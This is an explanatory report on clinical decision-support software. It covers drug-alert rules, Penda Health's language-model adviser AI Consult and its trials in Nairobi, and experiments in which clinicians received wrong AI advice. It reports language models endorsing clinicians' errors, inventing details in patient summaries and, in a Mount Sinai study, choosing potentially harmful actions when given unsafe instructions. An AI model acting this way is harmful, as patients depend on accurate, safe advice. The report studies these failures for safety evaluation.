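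Shanghai's rules missed a common overdose for months. The prescribing software filled in a default of "2" for mometasone, a nasal spray for allergies, meaning two sprays in each nostril, the adult dose. The checking software treated the "2" as the total for both nostrils, which is the correct dose for a child aged 3 to 11. A child that age whose doctor kept the default therefore received twice the recommended dose, and the software didn't flag it. Pharmacists noticed the mismatch and corrected the rule in April 2024. The rules had been flagging only two to four wrong doses of the spray a month, and they flagged 3,022 in May.

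Over the rest of the year, the corrected rule flagged roughly 2,000 prescriptions a month. If doctors prescribed the spray the same way before the correction, thousands of children's overdoses had passed without a warning. Tang and colleagues did not measure whether any child came to harm. The mistake began with a default, which is itself a recommendation. Override rates could not have revealed it because they cover only alerts that appear.

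Machine learning might select alerts better than fixed rules. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) describes MedAware, a system that flags prescriptions unlike those of similar past patients. At Sheba Medical Center in Israel, it raised almost 100 times fewer alerts than the older rules. Its alerts were five times more clinically relevant and led to more than eight times as many prescribing changes.

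If those ratios are per alert, as seems likely, the new system would have prompted only about a twelfth as many changes in total, with a hundredth of the alerts and eight times the rate of changes. Some of the lost changes may have been trivial, but before relying on a filter, a hospital should check a sample of the alerts it removes. At two medical centres in Boston, the existing software would not have raised 68.2% of MedAware's alerts. Reviewers judged about 80% of a sample clinically valid. The two systems therefore seem to find different errors, which is a reason to run both.

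A product can raise fewer alerts without missing more errors. AHRQ cites a test of two commercial products on the same patients. The one that used more of each patient's record raised 93% fewer alerts and had better sensitivity. But incomplete records can still cause false alerts. In *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* (2024), a pilot trial of carefully designed alerts for two newer blood thinners, 16 of 243 alerts were false for this reason.

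Masud and colleagues suggest using the patient's own history to filter allergy alerts. They estimate that hospitals could safely suppress 52% to 70% of these alerts because the patient had already received the drug. Suppressing 70% is risky because that figure includes patients who received the drug only before the allergy was recorded, and that dose may have caused the reaction. The 52% figure covers patients who received the drug after the allergy was recorded. Even for them, a record that a nurse gave the drug does not show that the patient tolerated it, so the filter should also check for a new reaction.

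*Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026) discusses letting software suggest a correction to the allergy record after the patient has taken the drug without trouble. This would remove the cause of the false alert and could let the patient have a better antibiotic. But if the correction is wrong, later prescribers will get no warning, so a clinician should confirm with the patient what happened before anyone changes the record.

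## A language-model adviser in Nairobi clinics

AI Consult, a tool at the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health, uses a language model to check a whole primary care visit, from first complaint to prescription. The drug alerts in Philadelphia and Shanghai checked single orders against fixed rules. AI Consult comments on the clinician's notes but leaves every entry and order to the clinician. Penda and OpenAI, which makes the language model, tested the tool in early 2025. A team led by Kenyan researchers then ran a randomised trial and reported the results in June 2026. In both studies, physicians who read the records rated clinicians who had the tool more highly, but neither study found a clear benefit to patients.

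Penda runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, with more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who diagnoses and prescribes independently after three years of training and a year's internship. Penda had already tried rule-based reminders in 2019 and 2020. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that the reminders and other quality work raised adherence to guidelines from the national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year. But clinical officers see patients with almost any condition, and the rules covered only some common ones.

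### Checks during the visit

The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, ran only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The version that Penda launched in January 2025 runs automatically. The record has separate fields for the patient's complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medications. Whenever the clinician leaves one of these fields after typing in it, the software sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. It also sends a prompt, a standing set of instructions that describes Penda's clinics, summarises Kenyan guidelines and gives examples of problems at each level of severity. The model returns a colour, a reason for the colour and an action for the clinician to consider.

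| Colour | Meaning | What appears | What the clinician has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell that opens the advice | Nothing |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up | View and acknowledge it before continuing |

A red alert is an interruptive alert but not a hard stop. For example, if a clinician writes notes on a feverish child without recording any vital signs, a red alert should appear as they leave the notes field. They can add the temperature and pulse, which triggers a new check, or acknowledge the alert and continue without adding them.

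Penda first ran the check only when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. When the check ran earlier, a red alert could pop up while the clinician was still typing. Acknowledging the alert counted as leaving the field, so the software checked the unfinished notes and raised another red alert. Engineers removed that trigger before the launch.

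Penda also needed several attempts to set the threshold for an alert. A hospital can change the alert threshold for a sepsis score by choosing a different number, but Penda had to reword the prompt and its examples. Early tests produced too many red alerts about details missing from the patient's history. It was reasonable to ask for these details, but clinicians would have had to change their note-taking drastically to record them all, so Penda made the prompt more lenient.

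### Alerts that clinicians missed

The original display had only red pop-ups. Testing before launch showed that many useful comments of moderate importance were not reaching clinicians, so Penda added the yellow bell. It added the green tick because clinicians had been waiting in case an alert was coming.

After the launch, Penda tracked the share of visits that clinicians "left in red", meaning that the last check in at least one category was still red. For clinicians without the tool, the software ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown, so Penda could calculate the rate for them too. At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the alerts were making almost no difference. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound.

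Staff then watched clinicians at work in every clinic. The software had become slow because so many people were using it at once, and its advice often arrived too late. Engineers rewrote the code to bring the average response time under three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. From March, a respected colleague in each clinic promoted the tool, managers discussed cases in which an alert had improved care, and each clinician was shown how their left-in-red rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others.

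Like the measure in the Philadelphia warfarin trial, the left-in-red rate counts compliance as success even when the software is wrong. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. Switching that patient to tablets might have cleared the alert and improved the clinician's ranking, but the patient could not have kept the tablets down. By the end of the study, at least a tenth of the clinicians with the tool left no visits in red. They may have fixed every real problem, or some may have stopped disagreeing with the tool.

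### The 2025 study

Korom and colleagues compared 39,579 visits at 15 of the clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda had randomly given half of the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. The 57 clinicians with access handled 20,589 visits, and the 49 without it handled 18,990. The paper's abstract gives the total as 39,849, which does not match the sum of the two groups.

OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits. The physicians, who did not know that the study involved an AI tool, read the notes, test results, diagnosis and treatment plan, and rated four aspects of care from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main analysis covered visits from 1 March, after the first month of use. The error rates below are approximate, calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report.

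| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 14 |

These are worthwhile reductions for a cheap tool, but the physicians still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with AI Consult. In February, before the coaching, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were only 6% and 4% and could have been due to chance. The later improvement may have come from the coaching, the faster software or both.

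The colours gave some information about treatment errors but were far from reliable. The physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the last treatment check was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. A clinician who takes a green tick as approval may stop looking for mistakes, which would lead to errors of omission. The colours gave no useful information about the choice of tests, where the error rate was around 30% whatever the colour.

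Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Random disagreement tends to hide a real difference between two groups, so it probably did not create the reduction in errors. A more serious problem is that the physicians judged only the clinicians' notes. AI Consult encourages fuller notes, and by the end of the study a typical note had 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. If two clinicians both ask about allergies and only one records the answer, that one will look more careful. Some of the reduction in errors, particularly in history-taking, may therefore reflect better notes rather than better care.

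Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, and about 39% responded. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most people with minor illnesses recover whatever the clinician does, so a study would need many more patients to detect an improvement. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of care, because those who had received medicines the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to do so than those who had received only appropriate ones.

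The median visit also took longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it, a considerable delay in a busy clinic. In a survey, every respondent in the AI group said the tool had improved their care, but only 36 of the 57 clinicians replied, and one of them commented that it "also can mislead".

Penda developed the tool with the supplier of its records software. OpenAI provided the model, paid for the study, helped analyse the results and chose the physicians who rated the visits. Seventeen of the 18 authors worked for Penda or OpenAI. Keeping the physicians unaware of the tool protected their ratings from favouritism, but not other decisions, such as what to measure and how to present the results.

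### Twelve patient safety reports

Any Penda employee can file a safety report when a patient is harmed or nearly harmed. Staff filed 12 reports during the study, and reviewers examined whether AI Consult had contributed to each problem or could have prevented it.

| What happened to the advice | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| The software produced relevant advice, but the clinician did not see it or did not follow it | 3, including one death | 3, including one death |
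| The software failed to suggest anything safer | 0 | 3 |
| Staff never entered the necessary detail, or the patient left before care was complete | 2 | 1 |

The patient who died in the group without AI Consult was a young adult who came in with chest pain and a fast pulse. The software, running silently, logged several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but did not show them to the clinician. It also logged hidden red alerts in two other cases in this group, one involving a missed investigation for anaemia and the other an unsafe prescription for a newborn.

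In the group with the tool, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died. The software had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This happened early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them, so nobody knows whether the clinician saw these alerts.

Korom and colleagues consider both deaths potentially preventable if clinicians had used the tool correctly. That is plausible, but the red alerts alone are weak evidence for it, because about 40% of all visits in the group without the tool ended in red. The alerts' recommendations are stronger evidence, because they matched the danger each patient was in. Even so, an alert would have saved the young adult only if the clinician had acted on it, the examination had revealed the cause and treatment had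 come in time. In the first weeks, clinicians who could see the alerts left about as many visits in red as those who could not.

The death also shows that, in silent testing, the software may log a correct warning that nobody sees until the patient has come to harm. A clinic could ask a senior doctor to watch the silent log for the most serious alerts, but this would make the comparison between the two groups less reliable, and the doctor would have to read many false alarms.

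In three cases, the tool did not suggest a safer course. One clinician wrongly diagnosed a child with a peptic ulcer, another prescribed a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy, and a third overlooked a positive test for the stomach bacterium *H. pylori*. The clinicians' right to refuse the tool's advice did not protect against these omissions.

The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had created a new risk, but staff filed only 12 reports for nearly 40,000 visits. The physicians found treatment errors in about half of the visits they read. Most errors never led to a report, and harm from plausible advice would be especially easy to miss.

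### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the follow-up trial, which ran at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then decided which events counted as treatment failure. Neither the assistants nor the panel knew which group a patient was in.

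| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The difference in treatment failure was not statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

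The raw rates slightly favour the group without the tool, while the adjusted figure favours the tool, probably because the two groups drew different proportions of their patients from each clinic. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. If treatment failed more often at Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to the tool, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. Estimates for individual clinics favoured the tool at 14 of the 16, although each was very uncertain. The tool may therefore have had a small benefit, but the trial did not demonstrate one.

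The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, a large effect for a tool that only comments on notes. Later simulations suggested that detecting a modest change in rare events such as hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial. The trial excluded patients who needed emergency stabilisation, so it offers little evidence about cases like the infant with low blood oxygen.

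The records improved, as in the 2025 study. The physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with the tool. Antibiotic prescribing for fever hardly changed, but spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the language model cost.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. It rated 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's decision about the advice was unjustified in 716 cases. Since most of the advice was sound, clinicians in many of those cases probably failed to act on it.

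Human review can therefore block good advice as well as bad. The trial added no incentives for clinicians to use the tool, which may have mattered because the larger effect in the 2025 study came after coaching and rankings. The trial also began four days after that study ended, in the same network, so some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from AI Consult. Either factor would have made a real benefit harder to detect.

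The trial was more independent than the earlier study. The Gates Foundation funded it, and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis. But Agweyu and colleagues disclose that two authors hold stock options in Penda and that OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool. They also describe the result as a benchmark for one model at one time. OpenAI has since released more capable models, which would probably give better advice from the same notes but would still lack any information the clinician had left out.

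### Wrong advice from thin notes

The most detailed evidence on how AI Consult goes wrong comes from its earlier, button-operated version. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had Kenyan physicians review 1,469 uses of that version between July and September 2024. The model's only information about each patient was the clinician's initial notes, and the physicians thought that 23% of these needed significant improvement or were totally inadequate.

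Some mistakes came from misreading shorthand. The model read a clinician's "FGC", meaning "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". In other cases it treated missing information as a negative finding. It wrote that one patient had no signs of dehydration, although the notes did not mention hydration. A colleague reading this later might think somebody had checked.

The model also lacked local knowledge. It flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. It could also omit an essential test. For a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen, it did not recommend a pregnancy test, which helps rule out a dangerous pregnancy outside the womb.

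When a clinician's notes are sparse, it is better for the tool to send the clinician back to the patient. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer, Njeri, who credits AI Consult with helping her discover an infant's heart defect. She heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Njeri said that on any other day the child "would have just gone home". One case cannot show how often this happens, but the decisive information here came from examining the child.

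The reviewing physicians found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of the 1,469 responses (7.8%), most often an inappropriate drug. They rated 37 of the 115 as major safety concerns. Penda's own quality team had earlier audited 100 uses of the same version and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could assess. At a rate of 7.8%, it should have found about eight cases. The outside physicians may have applied a stricter standard than Penda's team. One of these physicians flagged 10 of the 37 major concerns.

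Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared fully or partly in the clinician's final notes, though follow-up found no patients harmed as a result. The initial notes contained a safety problem in 547 visits, and the tool helped reduce the risk in 118 of them (22%). In 362 visits, clinicians continued with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful guidance than on beneficial guidance.

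That comparison is probably misleading. The team re-examined the major concerns and found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. An endorsed mistake stays in the final notes if the clinician does nothing, but the clinician has to change the plan for a correction to take effect. The difference between 58% and 22% may therefore be partly due to people's tendency to leave their notes as they are. Other experiments, in which researchers planted errors in the advice, better test whether clinicians accept bad suggestions.

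A tool meant to catch mistakes still fails seriously when it endorses a clinician's mistake. The clinician gets what looks like a second opinion but partly repeats their own, as with the first Epic sepsis model.

### Unread records and unsafe instructions

A hospital patient's record may contain hundreds of notes, and a language model can make errors if it receives or uses only a few of them. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues on IP Insights, an Epic tool that summarises patients' records. The researchers collected 706 of its summaries at a seven-hospital health system and found that they used an average of 5.8% of the available notes.

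A reader cannot tell from the summary whether the unused notes contained something important, such as a bad reaction to a drug. Using few notes is not necessarily a fault, since hospital notes often repeat one another and a summary should be short. The tool was also inconsistent. When the researchers generated the summaries a second time, only 38% of the new summaries had the same meaning as the originals.

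To look for invented details, the researchers built an AI detector that checked each summary statement by statement. It flagged 11.8% of 40,452 statements in 671 summaries, or about seven of the 60 statements in an average summary. The exact rate is uncertain because the researchers validated the detector on only five summaries, where it agreed with physicians on 97% of statements. Even if all its mistakes were false alarms, a typical summary would still contain several invented details.

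Checking 60 statements against the original notes would take much of the time that the summary was meant to save. In a survey, 46% of clinicians were comfortable relying on the tool with little verification. That share is worryingly high for a tool with so many flagged statements, although Yesil Science presents it as a sign of scepticism. An invented diagnosis in a summary can also mislead a clinician even if the tool recommends nothing, because the clinician bases their own decision on the summary.

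Language models can also go wrong by following a harmful instruction, even when they have the medical knowledge to recognise the danger. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on an experiment led by researchers at Mount Sinai in New York. They gave 20 openly available models 601 cases, 100 of them derived from a database of real hospital records and the rest variations on 50 invented templates. Each model received an unsafe instruction and had to choose between safe and potentially harmful actions. In some runs, the researchers added a short reminder to verify the request or refer it to someone else if it conflicted with safety.

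Without a reminder, the models made a potentially harmful choice 16.6% of the time. Adding one cut the rate by about two-fifths, to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. Reminders are easy to add to a prompt, but about one choice in ten was still potentially harmful, and a clinician would have to notice it.

The experiment did not measure harm to patients, and its percentages do not estimate how often models give harmful advice in hospitals. The researchers deliberately supplied unsafe instructions, and the models picked from prepared answers instead of writing free text as AI Consult does. The more than 10 million responses came from repeating the same 601 cases under different conditions.

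When the researchers ran the same case ten times under the same conditions, the model gave the same category of answer every time in 80.4% of these groups of ten runs. In some of the other groups, it switched between safe and potentially harmful choices. A hospital that tests a reminder should therefore run each case many times, using the model and prompt it plans to give its clinicians.

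## Experiments in which clinicians were given wrong advice

In the Nairobi clinics, mistakes that AI Consult had endorsed often stayed in the clinician's notes. It was impossible to tell from the records whether clinicians kept these mistakes because of the software or would have kept them anyway. In experiments, researchers can separate the two by writing cases with known answers, deliberately putting errors into some of the advice and counting how often clinicians go wrong. In these experiments, wrong advice has made clinicians markedly less accurate, even those with long experience or special training.

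### A biased model for respiratory failure

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published one of the best-known of these experiments in JAMA in 2023. It concerned acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot supply the body with enough oxygen. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) can all cause it, and they are easy to confuse. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each read nine short written cases, or vignettes. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and the clinician judged how likely each of the three causes was.

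The researchers included two vignettes without advice to measure how well clinicians did alone. Six others included a model's estimates, and in three of those the researchers had deliberately biased the model. One biased model, for example, tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The explanations were heat maps, coloured overlays marking the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

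| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from no model |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

Michael Sjoding, one of the study's senior authors, said in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that finding the cause of respiratory failure can be difficult, so it made sense that a model could help. The standard model improved diagnostic accuracy a little, but the biased one reduced it by about four times as much. If a hospital's model behaved like the standard one for most patients and like the biased one for the rest, the harm would outweigh the benefit once about a fifth of its predictions were biased, or about a third if it also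 gave explanations. This estimate treats every wrong diagnosis as equally bad, which no hospital would do, but it gives an idea of how reliable the advice has to be.

The explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points lost with the biased model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians Struggle to Spot Biases in AI Diagnostic Model Despite Explanatory Data* reached the conclusion stated in its title, but the study was too small to rule out a useful benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the explanations' effect ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

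A heat map shows which parts of the image influenced the prediction, but not whether they should have. If a model has learned to associate old age with pneumonia, its map may highlight areas that have no bearing on pneumonia. A clinician who knows what a sensible map looks like could take that as a warning, but others may assume that the model has detected an abnormality there. The map also doesn't help the clinician work out what is wrong with the patient.

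Other experiments have found little benefit from heat maps even when the advice was mostly sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant.

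Explanations can also be wrong. *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4* (Price, 2024) discusses work by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Chiara Farronato on how doctors use information about a model's recommendations. Doctors who received a lot of accurate information did better than the model alone. Doctors who received only a little accurate information, or a lot that was only partly accurate, did worse than the model.

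### Language-model advice with planted errors

A language model can give its reasons in words, which a doctor can check against the case more easily than a heat map. But fluent, confident wording may make wrong advice more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible concern that the studies it covers had not tested directly.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan tested whether physicians trained in AI would catch a language model's errors. They recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half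 of the physicians received the original recommendations, which were free of errors. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three vignettes. Three other physicians, who did not know which group a participant was in, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
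|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points. These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because half of the second group's vignettes came with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the entire 14.4-point gap in first-choice diagnoses came from the three vignettes with flawed advice. The gap on those three would then be about 29 points, and physicians' accuracy on them would be roughly 62%.

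NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT's advice. If the others were unaffected, the gap on the flawed cases would be about 40 points among those who consulted it.

The trial compared bad advice with good advice. It had no group without advice, so it cannot show how much worse the physicians did than they would have without the tool. The course did not prevent automation bias. It may have reduced it, but the trial cannot show this because it had no untrained group.

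### The share of wrong advice that passes review

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that gives the most direct count of how often radiologists accept wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers had made up but the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

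Inexperienced readers rated only 19.8% of those 12 mammograms correctly, an average of nearly ten errors each. Very experienced readers averaged six or seven errors. Some readers may have rejected the suggestion and then chosen a different wrong rating, so the share of suggestions they accepted could be somewhat lower than the share of mammograms they rated wrongly.

| Experiment | Wrong answers after wrong advice | Wrong answers in the comparison | What the comparison was |
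|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | 80% | 20% | Correct advice |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced readers | 75% | 19% | Correct advice |
| Mammograms, very experienced readers | 55% | 18% | Correct advice |
| Six vignettes with ChatGPT (estimated) | 38% | 10% | Correct advice |
| Respiratory failure, biased model without explanations | 38% | 27% | No advice |

Only the Michigan experiment, in the last row, shows how often clinicians err on their own. They made 27 errors per 100 judgements without a model and 38 with the biased one. If all the biased model's predictions were wrong, clinicians failed to catch 38% of them. The true share was probably higher, because a biased model is sometimes right by chance and clinicians would have made fewer errors in those cases.

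Most of the 38 errors would have happened without the model. The 11 extra errors came from the 73 judgements that clinicians would have got right alone, so the advice turned at least 15% of those into errors. A hospital can use the 38% error rate to assess whether its reviewers catch wrong advice, but it needs the difference between that and the 27% error rate without the model to assess whether the tool leaves patients worse off when it is wrong.

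For the same reason, agreement with a tool is a poor measure of deference to it. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, 22 physicians in Japan read 16 vignettes, and 11 of them also saw an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses for each case. The list left out the correct diagnosis in half of the cases. It included about 70% of the diagnoses given by physicians who saw it, but also 55% of those given by physicians who did not.

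The pass rates vary widely, partly because some advice is harder to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is hard to verify independently. A radiologist choosing between neighbouring ratings has only the image to go on, while the respiratory vignettes also contained symptoms and laboratory results that could contradict the model. The ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammogram study may also have raised its pass rate.

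The same review finds that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often than specialists do, as the beginners did in the mammogram study. Price argues that medical AI may be most valuable where experts are hardest to find. A rural clinic with no radiologist, for example, has the most to gain from a tool that reads X-rays, but its staff would also be the least likely to notice a wrong reading.

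### Errors that doctors missed in discharge summaries

Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, describes a randomised trial in a children's emergency department that used errors the software made itself, not errors planted by researchers. In one group, staff assembled the discharge papers from standard templates. In the other, a language model running on the hospital's own computers wrote a draft, and a doctor reviewed it before signing. The researchers randomised 153 children and analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

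| Error in the AI drafts | Total | Doctors corrected | Doctors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement without support in the record | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 (18%) |
| Abbreviation expanded into the wrong words | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 (73%) |

Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so they were reading them. They caught most of the invented statements, perhaps because a doctor who has just examined a child remembers what happened. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it appears where the doctor expects a medical phrase, and it may read well. A wrong expansion from the right branch of medicine would not stand out the way AI Consult's misreading of "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" did in Nairobi.

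Across both kinds of error, 20 of 44 (45%) remained after a doctor had reviewed the draft. A hospital that tracked only how often doctors edited drafts would have seen a rate of 83% and might have concluded that review was working. Yesil recommends comparing the original drafts with the signed versions to find the errors that survived. This is good advice, but someone also has to check both versions against the record.

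The researchers judged none of the discrepancies in the doctors' final records to be serious, and families understood the AI-drafted papers no better or worse than the others. So doctors may have let these errors pass partly because they had little consequence. But a dangerous wrong expansion can look as plausible as a harmless one, and a rare dangerous error could easily not have occurred in a trial of this size.

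### What vignettes leave out

Participants in a vignette study cannot hurt anyone, so they may check the advice less carefully than they would on a ward. If so, the experiments overstate how often clinicians follow wrong advice. But clinicians also accept wrong advice when treating real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart traces that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in about a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment with blood thinners and heart rhythm drugs.

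That pass rate is lower than in the mammogram, ChatGPT or respiratory failure experiments. Real stakes may not be the only reason, because doctors learn to read heart traces early in their training and can check the label against the trace.

Time pressure, by contrast, probably makes wrong advice harder to catch in practice than in the experiments. The physicians in Pakistan had about 12 minutes for each vignette and nothing else to do. In Nairobi, a typical visit without AI Consult took 13 minutes, during which the clinician also had to talk to the patient, examine them and write the notes. Price writes that designers often imagine a reviewer with plenty of time and training, and that US rules on advice-only software rest on a similar assumption, while real clinicians are "always pressed for time".

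Vignette experiments also leave out colleagues, who can help a clinician or apply pressure. At St. Rose a doctor settled the dispute over fluids, and in Philadelphia a pharmacist phoned prescribers. Hart's charge nurse applied pressure, and a supervisor is much harder to refuse than a suggestion on a screen.

The most serious limitation of these experiments is that no patient is present. A vignette has to contain enough information for the experts to agree on an answer, so a careful reader can always find the evidence against the wrong advice. The experiments therefore measure whether clinicians notice that the advice conflicts with the facts in the vignette, but can't measure what happens when the decisive fact is missing, such as a catheter below the collarbone or a wife with a broken wrist. A clinician at the bedside might discover that fact, and so do better than the experiments suggest,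 while one who has only the record could not. Patients can also object, as some did to mistaken blood pressure prescriptions.

Some experiments have been more realistic. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, 19 intensive care doctors assessed six simulated patients with sepsis by examining a mannequin and reviewing its data, while an experimenter played the bedside nurse. They prescribed fluids and vasopressors for the next hour before and after seeing an AI's recommendation, which was sometimes unsafe. Eye trackers recorded where they looked.

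The doctors paid more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones, so they seem to have noticed that something was odd. But they did not look at the explanations more when the advice was unsafe, which is when an explanation should be most useful. There was also no clear relation between how useful the doctors said the explanations were and how much they had looked at them. A hospital will therefore not learn much about whether staff use a tool's explanations by asking whether they like them.

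*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a system that made suggestions while the doctor was talking to the patient in a simulated consultation, and also found a sign of overreliance. Suggestions at that stage may influence which questions the doctor asks, and a later reviewer cannot see the gap in the record left by a question nobody asked.

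### Aids for the reviewer

A warning about a specific recommendation might help more than an explanation. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings in a second randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training judged six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained clinically significant planted errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a percentage rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families.

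Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), about half the size of the 14-point drop that planted errors caused in the earlier trial. The comparison is loose because the two trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT. The score also covers all six vignettes, so part of the gain may have come from physicians trusting good advice more. The group received the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

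The ratings are a second opinion from other software, which probably finds planted errors more easily than any other kind. The researchers altered one model's advice but left the case description intact, so the three other models could compare the two. In a hospital, all four models would read the same record. If it omitted that the patient was on dialysis, they might all approve the same infusion, and the doctor would see a green light. Physicians likewise found treatment errors in many visits that AI Consult had marked green.

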